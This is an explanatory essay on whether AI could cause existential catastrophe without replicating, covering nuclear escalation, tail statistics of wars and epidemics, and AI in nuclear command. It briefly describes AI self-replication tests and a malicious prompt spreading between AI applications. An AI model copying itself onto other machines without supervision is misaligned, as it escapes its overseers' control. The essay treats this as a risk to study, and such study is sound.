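# Existential AI catastrophe without replication: nuclear escalation, seized infrastructure, entrenched power and gradual disempowerment

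## What does it mean to say that replication makes a catastrophe existential?

An existential catastrophe is an event or process that ends humanity or permanently destroys most of its potential. Most disasters, even terrible ones, fall well short of that. People who study catastrophic risk often cite replication as what sets the exceptions apart. A pathogen released once can pass from person to person until it has reached nearly everyone, whereas a bomb's direct damage is limited to the area its blast, fire and fallout reach. According to *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (2023), a study of whether chatbots could help students obtain dangerous viruses, the virus behind COVID-19 killed at least 20 million people, considerably more than would die if a large nuclear device went off in a major city.

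The answer matters for artificial intelligence because several of the disasters researchers fear from AI seem to involve no copying. AI could help start a nuclear war. One AI system could gain control of the infrastructure people depend on. A small group could use AI to take power and hold it permanently. Or people could gradually lose influence over their economies and governments as AI replaces them in the roles that gave them a say. If only things that replicate can threaten humanity's whole future, none of these four dangers can do so. Otherwise, precautions aimed at replicators will miss some of the worst outcomes.

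### Where the claim comes from

The best-known version is *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, which Bill Joy, cofounder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published in *Wired* in 2000. Joy worried about genetics, robotics and nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of atoms). He argued that these technologies put accidents and abuses within reach of individuals and small groups because they "will not require large facilities or rare raw materials", only knowledge. He called the result knowledge-enabled mass destruction and wrote that self-replication would hugely amplify it.

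In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compared nuclear weapons with bacterium-sized robots that copy themselves and feed on organic matter. Building the robots would require neither rare radioactive isotopes nor the large, easily identified plants that a bomb programme needs, and he thought they would be considerably easier to develop than an effective defence against them.

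Recent writing on AI makes much the same argument about pathogens instead of robots. *Misuse Risks*, part of an online textbook on AI safety, contrasts conventional weapons, whose effects are local, with engineered pathogens that "can self-replicate and spread globally". *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) draws the same contrast and calls AI-enabled bioweapons a "qualitatively different threat class" because they replicate and because attack costs much less than defence. The textbook puts the cost of developing a new virus at about $100,000 and the cost of creating a vaccine at over $1 billion. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) emphasizes speed, warning that biological threats grow exponentially, so a single attack could cross the world before anyone mounts an effective defence.

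These authors do not all make the same claim. Joy's point is about amplification, while the textbook's sentence is about geographic reach rather than extinction. The same part of the textbook traces how many people one person could harm with the most powerful tool of the day: about five with a rock, 100 with a bomb, 250,000 with a nuclear weapon in 1945, and almost 5 billion, roughly 60% of humanity, in a nuclear winter, the global cooling that could follow a large nuclear war. None of these tools replicates. *Catastrophic AI misuse*, from the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, makes an even weaker claim, listing replication as one of several abilities that make pathogens dangerous, alongside infecting, killing and spreading undetected.

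"Replication thesis" is therefore a convenient label for a family of claims that replication makes an otherwise bounded harm existential. No school of thought goes by the name, and it would be unfair to hold Joy or the textbook to every version of it.

In these arguments, replication does three things. It supplies the means of harm, so an attacker needs no stockpile. It extends the harm's reach to places the attacker never goes. And it makes the harm persist, since a few copies that escape removal can start the process again. Distinguishing supply, reach and persistence is useful because something else might provide any one of them. A factory can provide the supply, for instance. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that one deadly insect-sized drone for every person on Earth would fit inside a single large aircraft hangar.

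### What counts as existential

Bostrom (2002) defined an existential risk as one that threatens to wipe out intelligent life that began on Earth, or to reduce its potential drastically and permanently. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom 2013) kept this idea and sorted the outcomes into four classes. Humanity may go extinct early, survive but stagnate permanently before reaching technological maturity, reach maturity in an irreparably flawed form, or reach it in good shape and then ruin its prospects. The philosopher Toby Ord (2020) defined an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

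On all these definitions, the loss of the future matters more than the number of deaths. Bostrom illustrates this with a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Most people think the difference between peace and the 99% war is greater than the difference between the two wars. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much greater, because civilization is only a few thousand years old and the Earth will stay habitable for perhaps another billion. A disaster that kills a large share of humanity but may leave room for recovery is a global catastrophe, and it takes a further argument to show that it is also existential.

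"Potential" turns out to be a slippery word. Hilary Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, compares the available definitions and finds extinction alone too narrow. It leaves out a totalitarian regime that takes permanent control of the world, and it leaves out survivors of a nuclear war who live at subsistence level and never rebuild. But suppose "potential" means the value of the best future that is still possible. Then a world dictatorship with a 1% chance of being overthrown has destroyed no potential, because a good future remains possible. Greaves thinks such a dictatorship should still count. She leans, tentatively, towards a definition in terms of expected value, which is the average value of the possible futures, each weighted by its probability. In simplified notation, an event C is an existential catastrophe if

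E(V) − E(V, if C) > α × [E(V) − E(V, if X)]

where V is value, X is the immediate and painless extinction of humanity, and α is a large fraction. Greaves suggests that 90% would do for α, and that 50% would also be reasonable. At 90%, an event qualifies if it destroys more than nine-tenths of the expected value that immediate extinction would destroy. The 1% dictatorship passes easily, provided that life under it is worth little.

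In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) separate three endpoints and ask what an argument for each would have to explain.

| Endpoint | What humanity loses | What an argument for it must explain |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Every living member of *Homo sapiens* | Why nobody survives, although people live scattered across the planet and depend on infrastructure to different degrees |
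| Irreversible collapse | The capacity to keep or rebuild a viable civilization, though people may remain alive | Why the survivors could never rebuild, as opposed to needing centuries |
| Permanent disempowerment | Meaningful influence over civilization's direction, and every realistic means of regaining it, perhaps amid prosperity | Why people could not take back the authority they had given up |

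The endpoints can overlap, but evidence for one is not evidence for another. Extinction is a particularly demanding endpoint. *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) argues that to cause extinction, a catastrophe must kill everybody or prevent a long-term recovery, and that anything that kills directly must reach people in disaster shelters, submarine crews and isolated peoples.

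Sienicki and Sienicki also break the total probability of an existential outcome, E, into two parts. If D is a civilization-scale disaster that comes about through AI, and Q is the chance of avoiding all three endpoints once D has happened, then

P(E) = P(D) × (1 − Q) + P(E without D)

The formula gives no estimate, but it shows where replication could matter. Replication provides supply and reach, which raise P(D), the chance that a harm becomes a civilization-scale disaster. Persistence is more relevant to whether humanity then fails to recover. The last term covers cases such as a gradual and permanent loss of human influence, where there may be no acute disaster for a replicator to spread.

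Whether a scenario can refute the claim that replication is necessary for existential catastrophe depends on the definition of "existential". A regime might use AI to rule the world permanently, without any replication, while billions of people go on living. This would be a direct counterexample on the definitions of Bostrom, Ord and Greaves, which count such a regime as an existential catastrophe, but not on a definition limited to extinction. A critic who cites dictatorship against an author who wrote only about extinction has therefore changed the subject. A defender does the same by using the broad definition to stress how much is at stake, then switching to the narrow one when someone mentions dictatorship.

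Who counts as humanity is also ambiguous. Bostrom and Greaves mean intelligent life that began on Earth, which could include non-human successors. Greaves allows that replacement by artificial intelligence need not be a catastrophe if the successors had the intelligence and sentience that make humans special. Sienicki and Sienicki define extinction biologically, and they assume that in the scenarios they study, the end of the species would also end its prospects.

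### What counts as replication

The word "replication" covers several processes, and the thesis can look true of one and false of another.

A system self-replicates when it makes working copies of itself without a person deciding on each copy. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) gives a demanding definition for AI, in which an agent must put a complete, functional replica of itself on other machines without human supervision. The replica includes the model's weights (the numbers set by training), its application code and the software environment it runs in. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) separates the propensity to do this from the capability to succeed. Tests have shown self-replication under set conditions, but *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) found conflicting evidence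 on whether AI could sustain it under realistic conditions.

Copying by people differs from a system copying itself. A company that serves one model to many customers may run thousands of instances, or running copies, of it, but the company chose that number and can reduce it. People also copy weapons. Joy remarked that biological weapons take enormous effort to create but that others could then easily duplicate them, which is why he admired the United States for giving them up unilaterally.

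In payload replication, the harmful agent multiplies whether or not the AI behind it does. For example, an AI model might help a terrorist design a contagious virus without ever copying itself. In 2024, researchers demonstrated a malicious prompt that spread from one AI-powered application to another, though the models themselves did not replicate.

Not every biological weapon causes harm that spreads by itself. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes the anthrax letters of 2001 in the United States, which killed five people and infected 17 others, as among the worst biological attacks in history. Anthrax bacteria multiply inside a victim but do not normally pass from one person to another, so the outbreak could hardly grow beyond the people exposed to spores from the mail. A harm spreads by itself only if its cases produce new cases,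 and the average number that each case produces is called the reproduction number.

Finally, "replication" can refer more loosely to the spread of an idea or practice. *Classifying Global Catastrophic Risks* (Avin, Wintle and colleagues, 2018) includes "cultural replicators" among the means by which a catastrophe could go global, and mentions ideologies and viral videos as examples of ideas that encourage their own spread. A business practice might count too. For example, a firm replaces its managers with AI, its costs fall, and its competitors imitate it, without any AI system copying itself.

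If imitation counts as replication, almost every worldwide change involves replication, and the thesis becomes nearly impossible to refute, but we learn very little from it. Under a stricter and more useful test, a route to catastrophe is non-replicating if neither self-replication nor payload replication occurs along it. It is still fair to ask how far the route depends on deliberate copying or on imitation, since a scenario centred on a single AI system may implicitly require a million instances of it.

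### Necessary, sufficient or typical

If the thesis means that replication is necessary for a catastrophe to become existential, one credible counterexample would refute it. Asteroids and comets refute the unrestricted version, because they do not replicate and a large enough one could end human life. Bostrom put the size needed at more than 1 kilometre across, and probably 3 to 10, and scientists link the extinction of the dinosaurs to an object of 10 to 15 kilometres. A defender therefore has to limit the claim to harms caused by people or their machines, and the version tested here is about AI. Refuting that version requires a non-replicating route by which AI leads to a stated endpoint. Bostrom's own list of possible causes of extinction gives little support to the claim of necessity, since it places all-out nuclear war right after the deliberate misuse of self-replicating robots.

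If the thesis means that replication is sufficient, then every harm that replicates must lead to an existential outcome. A single replicator that stayed bounded would refute this, and there have been hundreds. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) cites an encyclopedia that lists 474 epidemics over 500 years, all of which humanity survived. Bostrom counted even the Black Death and smallpox among the "mere ripples" on the surface of life as a whole. In *Promise and Peril* (2000), a reply to Joy, the inventor Ray Kurzweil pointed to computer viruses. He said that defences against them had been largely effective, and he put the damage at much less than a tenth of 1% of the benefit of the computers and networks that carry them. He nonetheless shared Joy's concern about self-replicating technologies.

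A defender can answer that survivors' records will only ever contain survivable epidemics. The 2021 paper itself argues that some genetic sequence may well code for an "end-times" microbe that would collapse civilization. This worry is reasonable, but it shows only that a replicator could be existential, not that every replicator is. The pathogens that *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes as most dangerous would also resist treatment, lie dormant for longer and kill almost everyone they infect. If the argument needs those properties too, replication is only part of what makes the catastrophe existential.

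The remaining reading is that replication is typical. This could mean that most existential catastrophes would involve it, or that replicating threats are more likely than others to become existential. One counterexample can't refute either claim. That would require comparing frequencies or probabilities, and since humanity has never had an existential catastrophe, the comparison has to rely on smaller disasters and people's estimates.

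The claim of necessity is the one most exposed to invented counterexamples. It is a claim about causes in the actual world, so a counterexample has to be something that could happen. A merely coherent story of a catastrophe without replication would be enough to refute the claim only if it were meant to be true by definition. Before the first atomic test, for example, some people feared that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere. Bostrom counts this as a real existential risk at the time, given what people then knew, but it later proved physically impossible, so it can't serve as a counterexample now.

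Ruling out the impossible eliminates very little. Greaves observes that almost nothing is strictly impossible, since even a quantum fluctuation could in principle restore an extinct humanity. Any line between a bare possibility and a serious one therefore has to depend on probability. Nobody can calculate that probability with much confidence for AI catastrophes, but one can check whether a scenario has missing steps. Sienicki and Sienicki set out an illustrative sequence for catastrophes that begin with a hazard: the hazard has real effects, the effects spread widely, attempts to intervene fail, civilization suffers a catastrophe, and recovery fails too. Each step needs its own evidence or argument.

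The last step, showing that the damage would be permanent, is the easiest to leave out. Bostrom wrote in 2013 that one might expect people to rebuild civilization eventually even after a complete collapse, perhaps following a global thermonuclear war, so a plausible story of permanent collapse needs an explanation of why they would not. A scenario of permanent world dictatorship likewise needs an explanation of why no revolt, rival or succession dispute would ever bring the regime down.

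## Why does replication produce extreme outcomes, and can anything else?

A harm that copies itself can start tiny and grow enormous because every copy can make further copies. Mathematicians model this with a branching process, an idea that dates back to Francis Galton's 19th-century work on how family names die out. Branching processes now also describe epidemics and neutrons in nuclear reactors. They explain why replication sometimes produces extreme outcomes and why most outbreaks stay small.

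### How one case becomes millions

Suppose one person catches a new disease. That person infects a random number of others, each of them infects a random number in turn, and the process continues until nobody passes the disease on. Let m be the reproduction number, here the average number of people each case infects. There is one case to begin with, then m new cases on average, then m², and so on. If m is below 1, the average size of the whole outbreak is therefore

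1 + m + m² + m³ + … = 1/(1 − m)

The average outbreak has 2 cases at m = 0.5, 10 at m = 0.9, and 100 at m = 0.99.

When m is exactly 1, the sum is no longer finite. Every outbreak still dies out, but a few become huge first. According to *Criticality and self-organization in branching processes* (2012), which applies the model to earthquakes and other natural hazards, outbreak sizes then follow a power law, with the probability of exactly n cases roughly proportional to n^(−3/2).

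Power laws are easier to compare through the chance that an event reaches at least a given size x:

P(X ≥ x) ∝ x^(−α)

Here α is the survival exponent, which is one less than the exponent for exact sizes, so an outbreak at m = 1 has α = 1/2. A tenfold increase in size makes an event 10^α times rarer, however large the event already is, so a smaller α means a heavier tail. With α = 1/2, an outbreak ten times as large is only about three times rarer.

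Human height does not have a tail like this. In *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, Clauset (2019) imagines a United States where heights follow a power law with the same average as today. About 180 million Americans would be 17 centimetres tall, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building.

Once m exceeds 1, an outbreak either dies out early by luck or takes off. Let q be the chance that it dies out. This happens only if every chain of infection begun by the first case's contacts also dies out. If the number of people each case infects follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of independent chance events, then

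q = e^(−m(1 − q))

For m = 1.5 the solution is q ≈ 0.42, so the outbreak takes off about 58% of the time. The fiftieth round of infection after the first case would then contain more than 600 million cases on average, although a real epidemic would slow before then as it ran out of people to infect.

| Reproduction number m | Average outbreak | Chance that one case leads to 1,000 or more |
|---|---|---|
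| 0.5 | 2 cases | Negligible |
| 0.9 | 10 cases | About 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 | No finite average | About 1 in 40 |
| 1.5 | No finite average | About 58% |

So replication by itself guarantees very little. A replicator with m = 0.9 is less dangerous than many things that don't replicate, and a small change in m around 1 greatly changes the outcome.

This growth explains two of replication's three tasks, supply and reach, since the attacker produces only the first case. The model also shows how strong the third, persistence, can be. If public health workers eliminate all but five cases while m remains 1.5, the chance that all five chains of infection die out by luck is 0.42 to the fifth power, or just over 1%. To stop the disease for good, they must find every case or bring m below 1.

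Without replication, an arsenal built over decades could still supply the weapons, the atmosphere or a communications network could spread the harm, and a government could make it last. But these examples don't show whether anything except replication can give a small initial event a real chance of becoming a gigantic one.

### Escalation without copies

*Criticality and self-organization in branching processes* itself acknowledges that much simpler processes also yield power laws. One of them resembles an escalating war.

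Imagine a conflict that begins with 1,000 deaths. With probability p it escalates, and the total rises to 10,000. With the same probability p it escalates again, to 100,000, and so on up the ladder. The chance of climbing at least k rungs is p^k. Reaching a death toll of x takes k = log₁₀(x/1,000) rungs, so at each rung

P(X ≥ x) = p^k = (x/1,000)^(−α), where α = log₁₀(1/p)

Escalation can produce a power law in deaths without replication. If the chance of reaching each successive rung of the escalation ladder shrinks by a constant factor while the number of deaths grows by a constant factor, the distribution of deaths has a heavy tail.

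One billion deaths is six rungs above 1,000. If p = 0.5, the chance of getting there is 0.5⁶, or 1 in 64, and α is about 0.30. If p = 0.2, the chance is 0.2⁶, or 1 in 15,625, and α is about 0.70. Raising the chance of each further escalation from 20% to 50% makes a billion deaths about 244 times as likely. AI could raise p, which is why researchers test how AI models behave in simulated crises.

Extreme outcomes here depend on each escalation multiplying the death toll. If each one instead added 1,000 deaths, reaching a billion would require 999,999 escalations in a row, and even at p = 0.5 the chance of that would be effectively zero.

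Escalation is formally a branching process, as a defender of the replication thesis might point out, because each level can lead to another. But each level leads to at most one more, so there is never more than one line of descent, and at p = 0.5 the conflict passes through only two levels on average, including the first. Such a short chain would rarely produce extreme outcomes if every level killed the same number of people. The extreme outcomes come from each level being larger than the last, which requires larger forces or more destructive weapons but no copying during the war.

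The result also doesn't depend on steps of exactly ten. *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law*, a review of how such distributions arise, describes the general version as a combination of exponentials. If one quantity is exponentially distributed, as the number of rungs roughly is here, and another grows exponentially with it, the second follows a power law. The steps can even vary at random. *Two Universality Properties Associated with the Monkey Model of Zipf's Law* (2015) describes a model in which sizes are repeatedly multiplied by random factors for an exponentially distributed length of time, and the largest sizes again follow a power law.

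However, the ladder depends on p staying constant. If p starts at 0.5 but halves at every rung because leaders become more frightened as the deaths mount, the chance of reaching a billion deaths falls from 1 in 64 to about 1 in 2 million, and the tail is no longer a power law. The ladder also has a top, because nobody can escalate beyond the weapons that exist or the people within their reach.

Evidence from real wars supports the general mechanism. *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (Clauset, Walter and colleagues, 2025) used yearly battle deaths from 1946 to 2008 and found that large wars become large because they escalate. They are not unusually long and do not typically begin with intense fighting. Each additional year of war carried about a 10% risk that the yearly death toll would roughly double, and about a 1% risk that it would rise tenfold or more.

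Clauset and colleagues then simulated wars with and without escalation. The version without escalation multiplied a war's initial severity by its duration, and it failed to produce large interstate wars. The version with random escalation closely matched the sizes of the 95 interstate wars fought between 1823 and 2003. This match is weaker evidence than it seems, because they had too few interstate wars to measure escalation in those wars separately. They used the pattern from civil wars instead, multiplying the starting sizes by 20 and making escalation twice as fast.

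In any given year of a war, fighting was as likely to subside as to intensify, a reassuring difference from the simple ladder. But in interstate wars, the risk of further escalation (p) did not fall as the death toll rose, at least within the range that history covers. Civil wars, by contrast, tended to de-escalate once they had become very large. Clauset and colleagues suggest that states can keep escalating because they can tax, conscript and draw in allies.

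A similar argument about AI is less convincing. Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, models an AI system that is stable until some parameter, such as computing power, crosses a critical threshold. The system then jumps to a new state, and losses follow a heavy-tailed distribution. The model involves no copying, but its heavy tail comes from assuming either that losses grow without limit close to the threshold or that the parameter itself has a heavy tail. In Perrier's main example, losses near the threshold grow only as a power of the distance past it, so the first assumption fails and a heavy tail must come from the parameter. The model shows that a sudden jump is compatible with extreme losses, but it is weak evidence that actual AI systems would produce them.

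### Harm as large as what one actor controls

Escalation takes time, but a second mechanism needs only one step. Suppose a failure, theft or deliberate abuse strikes one controller at random, whether a person, a company or a machine, and the harm is proportional to how much it controls. The harm then has the same distribution as control. If a few controllers are vastly larger than the rest, a few harms will be vastly larger too, even if they don't spread beyond the controller where they began.

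Many forms of control are this unequal. *Two Universality Properties Associated with the Monkey Model of Zipf's Law* lists firm and city sizes among the quantities that follow Zipf's law, a power law with an exponent close to 1, so a firm ten times as large is about ten times rarer. Wealth is similar. *Tax Migration as Social Contagion* (2026), a study of the Scandinavian debate over wealth taxes, examined a list of 400 large fortunes from 2011 to 2025 and found an average survival exponent of about 1.30, with no trend over time. In 2025 the largest fortune on the list was about 210 times the smallest.

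Large controllers are less rare when control is more concentrated. With an exponent of 1, a controller a thousand times larger is a thousand times rarer, but with an exponent of 0.5 it is only about 32 times rarer. In the limit, one controller has everything and the tail disappears, because any serious failure is a failure of the whole. An outage of infrastructure that everyone shares is close to this case.

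The conflicts in Colombia, Yemen and Syria are examples of harm that depends on the size of the group responsible. Researchers have modelled armed groups as clusters of fighters that merge and break apart. According to *Patterns in Conflict Dynamics in Yemen and Syria* (2026), such a model predicts that deaths per attack will approximately follow a power law. *Explaining conflict violence in terms of conflict actor dynamics* uses a model of group behaviour to interpret the severity of attacks in Colombia. The support from Yemen and Syria is limited because that analysis took the power law from the model and considered no other distribution.

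Large controllers may be less likely to fail than small ones, which would weaken this second mechanism. Banks guard large vaults more carefully than small ones, and governments guard nuclear weapons more carefully than rifles. If a controller ten times as large is one-tenth as likely to fail, the survival exponent of the harm rises by 1. For firms it would rise from 1 to 2, so a harm ten times as large would be 100 times rarer instead of 10 times rarer. Large controllers can also be more likely to fail, because they attract more attackers. Concentration makes extreme harm possible in a single step, but the likelihood of that harm depends on who guards the largest controllers and how well.

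### Wars and epidemics compared

If only replication could produce heavy tails, epidemics but not wars would have them. The statistician Pasquale Cirillo and the risk analyst Nassim Nicholas Taleb studied both with nearly the same methods, so their results can be compared directly.

*On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2015) covers 565 conflicts between the years 1 and 2015, each with more than 3,000 casualties. *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2020) covers 72 epidemics since 429 BC, each with more than 1,000 deaths. Cirillo and Taleb analyzed both datasets with extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that concentrates on the largest events. They fitted the tail above 25,000 casualties for wars and about 200,000 deaths for epidemics, and reported a parameter ξ, which equals 1/α.

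A difficulty arises when ξ exceeds 1. The fitted distribution then has an infinite average, which makes no sense for deaths, since no war or epidemic can kill more people than exist. Cirillo and Taleb dealt with this by stretching the scale. They replaced each death toll Y with

φ(Y) = L − H × log((H − Y)/(H − L))

where L is the smallest toll considered and H is the world's population, which they took as 7.2 billion for wars and 7.7 billion for epidemics. Far below H the formula leaves Y almost unchanged, but as Y approaches H the transformed value goes to infinity. They could therefore fit an unlimited distribution to the transformed figures and convert the results back into finite numbers of deaths. For epidemics with more than 200,000 deaths, this raised the estimated average from 13.9 million to 20.1 million.

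Two other studies provide a check. *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2018) analysed the 95 interstate wars from 1823 to 2003. The 2019 chapter gives an exponent of 1.53 for wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths. *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (Marani, Katul and colleagues, 2021) assembled 395 epidemics from 1600 to 1945, 182 of which had known durations and death tolls. It measured each epidemic's intensity, meaning its deaths divided by world population and by its duration, partly to avoid the problem of the upper limit.

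All the published results have to be converted to survival exponents before they can be compared. The 1.53 for interstate wars looks almost identical to the 1.50 that Cirillo and Taleb found for wars in general, but the first is an exponent for exact sizes and the second is ξ.

| Record | Measure of severity | Published estimate | Survival exponent α | How much rarer a tenfold larger event is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
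| Wars, Cirillo and Taleb | Casualties | ξ = 1.50 | 0.67 | 4.6 times |
| Interstate wars, Clauset | Battle deaths | Exponent for exact sizes = 1.53 | 0.53 | 3.4 times |
| Epidemics, Cirillo and Taleb | Deaths | ξ = 1.62 | 0.62 | 4.1 times |
| Epidemics, Marani and colleagues | Deaths per head of world population per year | ξ = 1.40 | 0.71 | 5.2 times |

Wars have tails about as heavy as those of epidemics. The first three rows are roughly comparable, but the last measures something different and shows only that epidemic intensity is heavy-tailed too. The exponent for all wars is close to the 0.70 of a ladder with p = 0.2, although this doesn't prove that wars climb such a ladder, because different mechanisms can produce the same exponent.

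The figures are too uncertain to rank wars against epidemics. For epidemics, ξ has a standard error of 0.52, which alone allows α to be anywhere from about 0.47 to 0.91, a range that includes every other exponent in the table.

The physicist Álvaro Corral doubts that epidemics follow a power law. In *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"* (2020), he reanalysed the same 72 epidemics and found that a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the death toll follows a bell curve, fits them equally well. A log-normal distribution can still produce enormous events, but its average is finite and its tail eventually falls faster than any power law. A power law did about as well as the log-normal only for the 21 largest epidemics, those with more than about 350,000 deaths. The estimated exponent also kept rising as Corral raised the cutoff, as one would expect if the data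 were log-normal.

Cirillo and Taleb had tested their result by changing every death toll by up to 20% and by removing up to seven epidemics at random, and ξ stayed above 1. These tests address errors in the data, but Corral objects that another kind of curve fits the same data. He seems right about the limits of 72 observations. But his objection hardly supports the view that replication makes the difference, because it weakens the evidence that epidemics have a special, extremely heavy tail.

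A better objection to the comparison is that some of the war totals include deaths from famine and disease, so replicating pathogens may have contributed to the tail for wars. Cirillo and Taleb acknowledge that these deaths may be hard to separate from those caused by direct violence. The data on interstate wars largely avoid this problem because they count battle deaths and leave out civilians. Their tail is, if anything, heavier, and disease among civilians is unlikely to explain it.

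The Black Death killed a larger share of the world's population than any war in the data, which favours the replication thesis. It killed about 35%, while the deadliest war by this measure, the Three Kingdoms conflict in China, killed about 19% over nearly a century. Both figures are rough estimates, and two events can't establish a rule, but they are consistent with the weaker claim that replicators can reach a larger share of humanity even if wars have equally heavy tails.

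### From many deaths to permanent loss

These curves can be extended mathematically until they reach extinction. With the survival exponent for interstate wars, a war with a billion battle deaths would be about nine times rarer than one the size of the Second World War, which Clauset estimates has a 43% chance of happening at least once in a century. In Nautilus' interview *Here's Why Our Postwar Long Peace Is Fragile*, Clauset warned against using such figures as predictions and described them as mathematical calculations.

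If the same curve is extended further, a war that killed 8 billion people would be only three times rarer than one that killed a billion. Nothing in the data supports this, because the last survivors would include the people who are hardest to reach, and past wars don't show how quickly the chance of killing them falls. *Moments of undersampled distributions* (2024) similarly argues that, for epidemics, a power law can be useful for fitting a finite set of data, but using one to calculate averages is absurd when the population limits the number of deaths.

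Estimates for epidemics have the same weakness. In a conference abstract, Marani and colleagues (2021) calculated that a pandemic killing most of humanity would now occur on average more than once every 12,000 years, if a vaccine or treatment took a year to arrive. A pandemic that killed half the world's population in one year would be nearly 90 times as intense as the influenza pandemic of 1918 to 1920, the most extreme event in their records. The estimate thus depends on the curve keeping its shape far beyond any observed epidemic.

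Even a correct estimate of deaths would not show whether the damage was permanent. Cirillo and Taleb's table lists a world population of 392 million at the time of the Black Death, the worst epidemic on record, and 461 million by 1485. The epidemic was a global catastrophe by any ordinary measure, but humanity recovered within a few generations. No dataset of past wars or epidemics contains an existential catastrophe or measures what would have prevented recovery. A regime that took permanent control of the world without killing many people would barely appear in such data.

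## Could a nuclear war that AI helps to start be existential?

More than 12,000 nuclear warheads remain in the world, according to UA.News' *First nuclear weapons ban treaty review conference opens at UN* (2026). Nothing in a nuclear attack multiplies except the fission chain reaction inside each warhead, so a nuclear war that AI helped to start would be a non-replicating route to catastrophe. Whether it would be existential depends on whether billions of people would die, whether everyone would die, and whether any survivors could rebuild. The evidence on each of these questions is very different, though people often treat them as one.

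AI could increase the danger from nuclear weapons by making a war more likely to begin, or more likely to grow from a few explosions to a few thousand, even without making the weapons more destructive.

### How AI could bring a war closer

Early-warning systems have raised false alarms for as long as they have existed. RTVI's *Американский Think Tank*, a Russian-language news report on an article by the political scientist Nathan Orlando, describes two. On 5 October 1960, a radar station in Greenland warned the North American air defence command that Soviet missiles were coming, with a stated probability of 99.9%. The radar had detected the Moon rising over Norway. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet system showed five American missiles approaching. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, reasoned that a real first strike would involve far more missiles and treated the alarm as false.

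AI could make such alarms rarer. The United States already uses semi-automated systems to detect and track possible launches, and AI could improve how they process and verify information, as Agahi notes in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (2026). But because real attacks are so rare, even a very accurate system can be wrong most of the times it sounds. Suppose a system checks for an attack once a day, never misses a real one and raises a false alarm on 1 day in 1,000. Suppose also that the chance of a real attack is 1% a year, or about 1 in 36,500 on any given day. When the alarm sounds, the chance that the attack is real is

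(1/36,500) / (1/36,500 + 1/1,000) ≈ 2.7%

If AI made false alarms ten times rarer, the share of alarms that are real would rise to about 21%, so nearly four in five would still be false. The better system could be more dangerous than the old one if officers came to trust it completely. Engineers also have no recordings of a real nuclear attack to train or test it on.

The other problem is that people may have too little time to think. Petrov reached the right answer with a simple argument, but he needed time to think of it. Orlando says an intercontinental missile takes under 30 minutes to arrive, and warns that neighbouring enemies, nearby submarines and hypersonic missiles could cut the time for a decision to as little as three minutes. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* argues that it is unclear what human control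 means if AI speeds up events so much that people must rely on AI to keep up.

AI could also influence leaders by advising them. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit, lists intelligence analysis, targeting and decision support among the uses of AI already entering the nuclear enterprise. An AI system that overestimated an enemy's hostility, or presented a limited strike as controllable, could change a president's decision even if it had no authority of its own.

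A government might go further and delegate the launch decision. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or the Dead Hand, to guarantee retaliation if an attack killed its leaders. Under certain conditions, it could pass launch authority to a lower-ranking operator. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) argues that AI could also make nuclear threats more effective. A leader who threatens a nuclear strike may back down at the last moment for fear of retaliation. Handing the decision to a machine would remove that option, which makes the threat more believable.

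Schwartz and Horowitz tested the idea on more than 100 British MPs and more than 1,000 members of the public. In their scenario, Russia attacks Estonia and threatens NATO with a nuclear strike if it intervenes. According to Fakti.bg's *Artificial intelligence can make nuclear threats more convincing*, automating the threat made the public over 13% more likely to believe Russia would carry it out, and made MPs about 9% more likely to support abandoning Estonia's defence. Most participants did not change their position, but even a modest advantage gives governments a reason to automate their nuclear threats or pretend that they have.

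AI could raise the danger without being part of the command system. Nuclear deterrence depends on enough weapons surviving an attack to launch a second strike, and submarines are valuable for this because they are hard to find. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, two former US officials discuss whether future AI could reliably detect them. A government that feared losing its submarines would have more reason to launch before an attack was certain, or to delegate the decision to launch, even if the enemy's detection system didn't work.

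### What governments have promised

Several nuclear-armed states say that humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France jointly committed to human control in 2022, and the United States and China reached an understanding in 2024 that humans should make the launch decision. *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (News India Times, 2026) reports that India took the same position at the United Nations in October 2026. These are political statements, and no treaty enforces them.

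Attempts to go further have met resistance. In 2025 the General Assembly demanded human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI. This demand covered the whole command system, not just the final decision. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) records 118 votes in favour, 9 against and 44 abstentions. Six of the nine nuclear-armed states voted against: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea. Three of them had made the 2022 commitment, so a vote against the resolution doesn't show that a state wants machines to launch weapons.

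On 4 December 2026, the 75 countries that belong to the treaty banning nuclear weapons also called for human control. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. weapons conference, warning of AI use, urges nuclear nations to ensure* (2026). New START, the last treaty with binding limits on US and Russian strategic arsenals, had expired that February.

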